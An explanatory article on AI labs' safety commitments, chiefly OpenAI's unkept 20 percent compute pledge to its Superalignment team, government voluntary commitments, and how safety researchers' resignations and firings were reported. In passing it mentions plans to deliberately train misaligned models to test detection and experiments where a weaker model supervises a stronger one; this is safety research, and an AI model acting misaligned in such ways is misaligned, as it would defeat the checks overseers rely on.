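# Reporting on safety team departures and unkept safety commitments at AI labs

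## Safety teams and safety commitments at AI labs

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and all five have made public promises about how they will manage the risks of their models. Since 2023 journalists have reported that labs broke up safety teams, lost safety researchers who then criticised them in public, cut testing short, and failed to keep their promises or rewrote them. Until recently almost none of those promises were legally binding, so much of what the public knows about whether companies kept them comes from reporters, former employees and non-profits that track the companies' conduct.

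### What a safety team does

A safety team studies, tests for or reduces harm from its company's own models. Some of this work concerns models already on sale. Staff attack the company's own system to find out what harm a user could get from it (called red-teaming), and build filters that block requests such as those for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, reports that in February 2026 the company set itself the goal of being at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside testers it rewards for doing so.

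Other safety staff work on the safety of models that do not exist yet. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to do this in July 2023, and *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the plan. Companies train their models to behave well by having people judge the output, and OpenAI expected that method to fail once models became much smarter than the people judging them. The team meant to build an AI system about as good as a human researcher at alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and then hand it much of the remaining work. To build it, the team would need AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside a model. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

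OpenAI described all this as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. So a lab that dissolves one team may still employ many other people who work on safety. But if it responds to reporting about the team by pointing to those people, that doesn't show that anyone took over the research it dropped.

### Why a company would promise this in public

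Hiring is a big reason for AI labs to publicly promise safety teams compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) used to train, run and study models. OpenAI's announcement was in large part a job advertisement. It urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, and invited applications. Research on large models takes a lot of compute, so a public promise assures candidates that they will have the means to do the job.

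In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which he says then "become much more interested" in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects are usually good but has a doubt about the mechanism, because people who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it influenced their choice.

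Keeping staff matters too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their employees will come to see them as the bad guys. Wiblin wants more people to pressure AI companies, so he has an interest in believing that pressure works, but Amodei's account suggests the same thing.

The promises could still have been sincere. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no way to control an AI system far more capable than people, and executives who believed this had a reason to fund safety research anyway. Relations with governments were another motive, since officials in 2023 were asking companies for voluntary promises as a step towards regulation.

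### Five kinds of commitment

The coverage concerns five kinds of promises, which differ in who outside the company could check them and who could change them.

A pledge of resources is a promise to devote a stated amount of money, staff or compute to safety. The best-known is from OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, which pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Only OpenAI could change the pledge, and outsiders could not check whether it was kept, because OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured, name an auditor or promise to report on the compute's use. When Fortune (2024) looked into the pledge, it had to rely on people familiar with the team's work.

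A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model shows them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three early examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three included conditions for halting development. Anyone can compare a framework with the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the company met its own standard. Anthropic set a red-teaming goal with a "Target date: January 1, 2027", and announced in October 2026 that it had finished early. The goal's date and wording are public, but the claim of success rests on Anthropic's own comparison of its automated system with its reward programmes. The company can also rewrite its goals, though it keeps an archive of those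 it has completed or "meaningfully modified", which makes changes easier to trace than if it simply overwrote the page.

Governments have also obtained promises from several companies at once. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outside experts red-team major new models, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy) and to publish a report on every significant new model. They made a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" but did not specify headcount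 or budget.

Anyone can check whether a company published a report with a model, but checking almost any other commitment on the list would require access to the company. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The wording also leaves loopholes. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the best available at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so companies could dispute whether it applies to a weaker release. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and the document has no procedure for amending them or withdrawing. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial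 Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The written terms of the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records that sixteen companies signed, including all five labs named above. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The policy database AGORA holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

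Outsiders could easily check whether companies met the publication deadline. The promise to stop is much harder to check because each company defines its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards suffice. Companies may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They can change their approaches if they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement, but said in the same UK announcement that it would obviously need regulation alongside it.

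Brokering a voluntary commitment does not give a government the means to check it. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

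Labs also publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, and statements of principles, which cover what the company itself will build or sell. Google, for example, opposes the use of AI in autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", in the wording of NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, told NDTV that this commitment is not binding. To check whether Google has kept it, an outsider would need to see the contract, know how the military used the model, and decide what counts as "appropriate". Google can also revise the position on its own.

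A company can drop a safety commitment by itself unless the law requires it. California's SB 53, reproduced by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its own framework. The company writes the framework and may change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state legislature could change the law, and Congress could override it. Wiblin reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Anthropic says it will rewrite that part of the draft.

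### Leaving, changing and breaking

Headlines often merge three claims: that people left, that a company changed a promise, and that it broke one. Each needs different evidence.

A departure is the easiest to establish, because the person who left usually announces it. Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. The resignation and endorsements are good evidence of what Coxon and some colleagues believe, but they are not evidence about any particular commitment.

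Grouping departures together can hide the different reasons people gave for leaving. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic within one week as a single story, and NDTV lists departures from three labs over two years. Among the reasons NDTV quotes, Turner objected to a military contract, Coxon objected to a race between companies, and Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, said the world was in "peril". Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's is the most direct complaint about how an employer treated safety work, but even his remark does not identify a promise that the company failed to keep.

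OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) links the firings to a disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that link and says, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that it fired the three for violating its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this account. They also urged OpenAI to honour its commitment to let outside safety monitors into the company, and OpenAI replied that it was finalising the contracts. Whether OpenAI keeps that commitment is a separate question from why it fired them.

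A reporter needs both the earlier and later wording to show that a company changed a promise. A change is not automatically a breach, since the Seoul signatories explicitly allowed for changes and SB 53 does too. It matters whether the company announced the change and explained it. A company that withdraws a promise before it falls due has not, strictly speaking, broken it, though someone who took a job there because of the promise may reasonably see little difference.

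Breach is the hardest to prove because it requires a commitment specific enough to be broken, a deadline, and evidence of what the company did. Fortune alleged a breach in 2024, citing a half-dozen sources who said the Superalignment team never received the compute it was promised. Politico's finding was more limited, reporting only a delay: developers had "yet to" provide pre-release access. A promise to empower safety teams is so vague that a company could cut a team in half and still argue that it had complied.

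### Main stories and dates, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and its compute pledge | OpenAI |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments | Fortune |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them | White House |
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputes | The Free Press Journal |
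| April 2024 | Politico reports that three of four developers have yet to give the UK pre-release access | Computer Weekly |
| 2024 | Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety researchers leave OpenAI | NDTV |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Fortune reports that the Superalignment team never received the promised compute | Fortune |
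| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | AGORA |
| February 2026 | Safety researchers resign from OpenAI and Anthropic | Barrett |
| July 2026 | Alex Turner announces his resignation from Google DeepMind | NDTV |
| 9 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| 1 October 2026 | OpenAI fires three safety researchers | The Free Press Journal |
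| 9 October 2026 | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals | ETV Bharat |

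## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

Unlike most safety promises, OpenAI's pledge of compute for its Superalignment work specified a percentage and a period, so reporters could ask whether the company had kept it. The answer depends on what total the 20 percent referred to and who was supposed to receive it.

### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligence, by which it meant AI systems much smarter than people. In a summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort".

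Strictly, OpenAI promised the compute to a research problem, though the pledge is easy to read as a grant to the Superalignment team, and much of the press later read it that way. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem but expected many other teams to contribute, so they could presumably use some of the compute too. The pledge is much harder to read as covering every kind of safety work, because OpenAI had distinguished the new team's work from its existing work on product safety.

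The amount was also unclear from the start. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI would dedicate a fifth of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would acquire by 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the pledge as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". The words "to date" in OpenAI's pledge support The Decoder's reading. Even so, OpenAI might have meant a fifth of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a single allocation of that size spread across all four.

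Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a post that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz discussed the pledge in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. They write that Altman had talked of endowing a prize, but in spring 2023 began to argue for an in-house team instead. They estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." If that is right, OpenAI benefited from the pledge as soon as it made it, regardless of what it later delivered.

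### How the team ended

The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Within hours, Leike posted only "I resigned" on X. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates that post to 15 May. Fortune's *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported Leike's departure at 8:43 that morning, New York time.

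Leike explained the resignation two days later, on Friday 17 May. In a series of posts, he said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder. Fortune's later report on the compute pledge mistakenly dates the resignation to that Friday. News that the team had been disbanded also broke that day, so the error could make it seem that Leike quit in response.

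Leike's complaint is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, because he co-led the team and made the claim under his own name within days of leaving. But the posts that the press quoted give no figure and do not mention the 20 percent pledge. The team could have been short of compute even if OpenAI kept the pledge, since researchers who train models can nearly always use more.

Bloomberg and Wired both reported on 17 May that the team had been dissolved, which nobody disputes, though people disagree about what it meant. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the group would no longer be a standalone entity and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". John Schulman, another co-founder, would be the scientific lead for alignment work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly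 Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* relays much the same account from Wired.

It is unclear when OpenAI decided to dissolve the team. The company told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Fortune reported that OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, only after Leike had resigned. Both could be true if managers started the reorganisation before announcing it, in which case the two leaders may have left partly because the team was already losing its independence. But OpenAI had just lost both heads of the team, which gave it an obvious reason to describe the dissolution as a plan already under way. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike after earlier disagreements with the company.

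Altman agreed with Leike on X that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer response. Axios reports that they claimed the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. The parts that Axios and Fortune quote do not address Leike's complaint about compute.

### Fortune's half-dozen sources

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) made the accusation explicit on 21 May. Half a dozen people told Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute, or anything close to it. Kahn describes them as familiar with the team's work, so they could be team members or colleagues elsewhere in the company. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit contracts allowed it to take back from employees who criticised it.

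The sources told Kahn that OpenAI allocated compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter, and that the team's share was far less than 20 percent. Researchers who needed more for a new project between budget meetings could request "flex" compute. The sources said the team's flex requests were routinely refused by leadership, even though the team's total never approached 20 percent. They said that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

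The report's detail makes it more credible than a general complaint about resources. If the team's quarterly budgets had amounted to a fifth of the 2023 capacity, OpenAI could have refuted the report with one figure. Its silence does not prove the claim, because a company may have other reasons not to discuss its compute with a reporter.

The report also has weaknesses. Kahn cites no budget document and gives no figure for what the team received. Only someone who had seen figures for OpenAI's total compute could work out the team's share, and Kahn does not say how many of the six sources had. The others may have been repeating what one or two managers told them, in which case the six accounts would not all be independent. People who lost a long fight over resources may also remember it as worse than it was.

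The sources disagreed about the timing of the compute shortage, which makes it less likely that they had agreed on a story. Five of them backed Leike's account and said the problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who was back within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Kahn printed both versions, which suggest different explanations. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. If the shortage became serious then, losing him could be the cause. If the team never had enough compute even when he was there, it seems more likely that OpenAI announced the pledge without putting it in the budget.

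In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute prevented the team's more ambitious projects.

A source said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team was never told whether to expect 20 percent every year for four years, 5 percent a year, or "1% or 2% for the first three years" with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. This makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it was following a plan, and for anyone else to say when it broke the pledge.

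### The New Yorker's figure

Farrow and Marantz reported a figure that Fortune did not have. In the passage thezvi quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

The two reports are consistent, but their sources may not be ten different people. Both magazines looked for people who knew the same team of about 25, and some may have talked to both. The New Yorker's sources seem to have been closer to the work, and their range of one to two percent is specific enough for OpenAI to contradict. But it is an estimate from memory, published almost two years after the team broke up. "The company's compute" presumably means everything OpenAI had at the time, whereas the pledge concerned what it had secured by July 2023.

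Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They cite no source for this exchange in that passage, though they interviewed Leike on the record. If Murati said it, it is the most damaging part of the story, because an executive who expected the compute to arrive in later years would have had every reason to tell Leike so. Kahn's sources said Murati was involved in the refusals, which makes the exchange more plausible but does not confirm it.

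Farrow and Marantz write that the researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, and add in brackets that OpenAI disputes this. In the quoted passage they report no denial of the one to two percent figure, the old cluster or the conversation with Murati, so the passage doesn't establish that OpenAI has denied the figure. Nor does it establish that OpenAI admits those claims, since a magazine may print only part of a company's response.

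Other outlets repeated the story with less precision. Tech Brew reported that the team got around 1 to 2 percent "on the oldest hardware", but one researcher had said this about most of the compute, not all of it. Its summary also leaves out OpenAI's objection. thezvi believes that OpenAI massively broke the promise and finds the New Yorker article mostly fair, but still places it in a "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

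### What the percentage could have meant

Suppose that the figure of one to two percent is correct. Whether it breaks the pledge is then partly a matter of arithmetic.

Let C be the computing capacity that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and suppose its total capacity later grew to 2.5C. The factor of 2.5 is only an illustration, because neither Fortune nor the New Yorker passage gives the actual growth.

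On the more generous reading, OpenAI had to give the research 0.20C in each of the four years, which is 20 percent of the original fleet but 0.20C ÷ 2.5C = 8 percent of the larger one. On the less generous reading, it had to give 0.20C in total over the four years. Spread evenly, that is 0.05C a year, or 5 percent of the original fleet and 0.05C ÷ 2.5C = 2 percent of the larger one.

The pledge could also mean that most of the compute would arrive at the end. If the team got 0.01C to 0.02C in each of the first three years, it would have received 0.03C to 0.06C by July 2026, and OpenAI would owe it the remaining 0.14C to 0.17C in the final year.

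| Reading of the pledge | Owed per year | Share of a fleet of 2.5C | Does a share of 1 to 2 percent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of 2023 capacity in every year | 0.20C | 8 percent | No |
| A fifth of 2023 capacity in total, spread evenly | 0.05C | 2 percent | Only at the very top of the range |
| A fifth of 2023 capacity in total, mostly in year four | 0.01C to 0.02C at first, then 0.14C to 0.17C | 0.4 to 0.8 percent at first, then 5.6 to 6.8 percent | Yes for three years, then no |
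| A fifth of everything secured by 2027 | A fifth of the current fleet | 20 percent | No |

One to two percent of a fleet of 2.5C is between 0.025C and 0.05C. The generous reading requires four to eight times as much. On the evenly spread reading, two percent is exactly enough and one percent is half of what OpenAI owed.

These results depend heavily on how much the fleet grew. If it had not grown while the team existed, one to two percent would have been only 0.01C to 0.02C a year, well below even the 0.05C of the evenly spread reading. The fleet would have had to reach 5C for a one percent share to meet that reading, and 10C for a two percent share to meet the generous one. Growth to 10C within ten months is hard to believe.

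The complaint about old chips is also weaker if one takes the pledge literally. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and by the following spring that was presumably the older part of its fleet, though OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received. But the age of the chips matters if the one to two percent is a share of machines, because the worst machines provide a smaller share of the total computing power.

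Fortune's sources, including one who listed several of these readings, still told Kahn that OpenAI had not kept the pledge. They all gave the same reason, that the team had never been given anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured as of July 2023. This is the natural standard for someone who joined or stayed because of the announcement, in which OpenAI said in the present tense that it was "dedicating" the compute. But such a shortfall does not by itself rule out a schedule under which most of the compute would come later, because that schedule would also have left the team far below 20 percent in its first year.

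OpenAI's behaviour counts against that defence. According to the sources, nobody told the team that there was a schedule, and leadership turned down its requests for more compute while it was far below the promised level. OpenAI then dissolved the team with more than three years of the pledge left, so the team could no longer receive any compute due in the fourth year. Someone who understood the pledge as a promise to the team had good grounds to call it broken in May 2024 on any of the readings. The grounds were weaker if it was a promise to a field of research, because other people at OpenAI could still have used the compute.

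### OpenAI restates the pledge

In a letter to OpenAI dated 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually devoting to such research. They knew of the allegation, since they cited Kahn's report in a footnote along with the original announcement.

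The senators' wording made the question easier to answer. OpenAI had pledged compute for aligning superintelligence, but they asked about AI safety research in general. They did not mention the Superalignment team in that question or ask how much compute it had received. They asked for an actual percentage only if OpenAI said no, so the company could say yes without revealing one.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years", in the words of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also said in the letter that it had always intended the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, not just to one team. Altman wrote on X the next day that "as we said last july"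 OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduces the post.

The previous July, OpenAI had said that it expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which gives some support to the claim that the compute was never for one team alone. But extending the pledge to "safety efforts" in general goes well beyond the original text. OpenAI could then count the compute it uses to test ChatGPT or filter harmful requests, which it had described in 2023 as separate work. If it already did a lot of such work, it might meet the new version of the pledge without giving any more compute to superintelligence alignment.

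Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date". Read literally, it promises a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, which is much more than a fifth of what the company had in 2023. With a fleet of 2.5C, the pledge would come to 0.50C a year. It is unclear whether Altman meant to enlarge the pledge or worded it loosely. Outsiders still could not check the figure, and now they would also need to know what OpenAI counts as safety work. Neither Kwon's reply, as Bloomberg reports it, nor Altman's post contains an account of the computing power the company had put toward the pledge so far.

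OpenAI first said publicly that the pledge had always been company-wide only after Fortune had reported the shortfall and senators had asked about it. That explanation would have been an obvious reply to Kahn in May, but OpenAI gave none. The timing does not help OpenAI's case, though it doesn't show that the company invented the explanation afterwards.

Some coverage did not mention the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* said that Altman "reaffirmed" the pledge. It also said that Leike had accused the company of not keeping it, which is more than Leike had said in the posts quoted at the time. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a correction to Altman's post proposed by a user of X, which one participant had rated helpful by the morning of 1 August. The user objected that the original commitment was to the superalignment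 effort, not to safety across the company. The note was right about the purpose, but it also stated as fact that the team never received the compute, for which the user had only Fortune's report to cite.

The four years end in July 2027. If the pledge is company-wide, as OpenAI says, and the 20 percent is a total, the company still has time to meet it, so outsiders cannot yet say it has failed.

### The case for breaking up the team

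OpenAI could have had good reasons to dissolve the team even if it had treated the team badly over compute. Two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought having a separate team might have been a problem from the start. They said that keeping safety researchers apart from the people who build the models can create an us-versus-them dynamic. That could hurt the research, because the team's methods would be useful only if the people who trained OpenAI's models adopted them, and colleagues who see safety researchers as rivals for chips are less likely to do so.

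Axios notes that Google and Meta had also reorganised safety and responsibility teams in ways that dispersed their members. All these companies argued that the work is better done throughout the company than in a separate group. Critics said a dedicated team is the best way to make sure that safety work gets the resources it needs and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team's experience only partly supports this, since it was a dedicated team that had been publicly promised compute and by most accounts still did not get it.

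Holmes also saw reasons for scepticism, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. The safety and security committee that OpenAI announced later that month consisted of Altman and three other existing directors, half of the eight-person board.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for a "very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. OpenAI had promised the 20 percent for the Superalignment team's task of preparing for models that did not exist yet. Working with existing models may still be a sensible way to do safety research, and many people in the field prefer it. Spreading the researchers across the company also removed the one budget line that an employee, a reporter or a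 senator could have compared with the pledge.

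## How resignations by AI researchers were reported

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Fortune's headline was *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The headline fairly summarized what Leike wrote. Coverage of other resignations often differed more from the researcher's own words. Most of these researchers published a letter, thread or essay that readers can compare with the coverage.

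Four frames recur in this coverage. One is safety against profit, as in Fortune's headline. Another is the insider's warning, as in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reporters who see a trend in several exits call it an exodus, as Fortune did in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Some commentators suspect a marketing stunt, as in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). The frame affects what readers conclude. Calling the departures an exodus suggests that a company can no longer do its safety work, while calling the warnings a sales pitch suggests that the danger is exaggerated.

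### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 and told The New York Times that he was worried about the technology. The same day, he wrote on Twitter that the article implied he had left so that he could criticise Google. He said he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Google said it remained committed to a responsible approach to AI. Hinton's warning was about the technology, and he made no allegation against Google that a reporter could have checked.

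Miles Brundage had a similar reason for leaving OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years. He was its senior adviser on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had no time for research he considered important and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and felt he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what he thought OpenAI needed to do. But he considered some limits on publishing reasonable, had helped write OpenAI's own, and still recommended the company to many people as a place to work.

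McKay reported Brundage's departure under a neutral headline, *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* grouped it with the resignation of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, a month earlier, though none of Brundage's stated reasons for leaving involved her.

Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question. Without those qualifications, the quote sounds like an accusation.

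The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's Substack, printed that qualification but elsewhere went beyond what Brundage said. The journalist concluded that OpenAI was policing Brundage's publications too harshly, while Brundage had said only that the limits were too much for him. The journalist may be right, but he is guessing at what Brundage left unsaid. He points out that someone who wants safety-minded people to keep joining OpenAI has a reason to hold back criticism when leaving. Brundage may also have been tactful because OpenAI had offered to support his future work, which he mentions in his farewell message to staff, reproduced in the newsletter.

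### The end of the AGI Readiness team

Brundage's team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready to handle increasingly powerful AI. OpenAI disbanded the team when he left. OpenAI's economic researchers, who had recently been part of the team, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and everyone else moved to other teams. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify how the other staff were being redeployed. He said he was helping to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam.

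The team was dissolved, but that doesn't establish whether its work stopped. The best evidence that some of it did comes from Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research and left before the end of the year. Her work had included tests for dangerous capabilities and the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). She told colleagues that she could see no place to continue this kind of work inside OpenAI.

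Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Researcher Quits OpenAI, Saying Its Trajectory Alarms Her* omits that remark and concentrates on Campbell's more general unease. Campbell wrote that she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and, in the same sentence, that change is inevitable with growth. The headline's "alarms" is stronger than "unsettled", and "trajectory" suggests a judgement about the company's whole direction. Al-Sibai acknowledges that it is unclear which changes Campbell meant, but notes that the period coincides with the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. The article contains no response from OpenAI.

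### Counting the people who left

To interpret a count of departures, readers need to know how big the team was, how many people would have left anyway, how many the company hired, and whether those who stayed still do the same work.

In August 2024, Fortune reported on an exodus of AGI safety researchers from OpenAI. Its source, Daniel Kokotajlo, had joined the company as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. Fortune named ten who had gone, including Leike, his co-lead Ilya Sutskever, and John Schulman, whom OpenAI had put in charge of alignment research only that May.

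The names make the story more credible, but Kokotajlo is the only source for the total of 30, and he had left OpenAI four months before the story appeared. The total also depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher. Fortune had reported that the Superalignment team had about 25 people after its leaders left, so a total of 30 allows for only about five other people at OpenAI who worked on long-term risk.

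Would 14 of those 30 people have left anyway? Goldman gives no normal rate of turnover, but The Obsolete Newsletter has figures that allow a rough comparison. Its author looked up the 29 OpenAI authors of four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found only five still at the company in late 2024. If the same fraction left each year for five years, the fraction that stayed each year was the fifth root of 5/29, or about 0.70. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people in the first eight months of 2024:

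30 × (1 − 0.70^(8/12)) ≈ 6

Kokotajlo's count is more than twice that. The comparison is crude, and some authors may be counted twice among the 29. But the comparison probably overstates normal turnover, because several of the authors left together to found Anthropic. If Kokotajlo's numbers are about right, AGI safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

The amount of safety work OpenAI lost is harder to determine. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, the company grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in about a year. If it hired nobody new for AGI safety, that group shrank from about 4 percent of staff to about 1 percent. But the count of how many of the original 30 AGI safety staff remained doesn't include new hires. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

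Reports of why people left are even weaker evidence. Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI shifted towards products, and said that staff who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI felt a chilling effect. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it, and suspected that others agreed, though he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not dispute the number of departures in a statement added a day later, but said it was proud of its record on safety and welcomed "rigorous debate".

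Two months later, The Obsolete Newsletter wrote that Fortune had reported that "more than half" of these employees had left. This overstated Kokotajlo's estimate of nearly half and attributed it to Fortune rather than to him.

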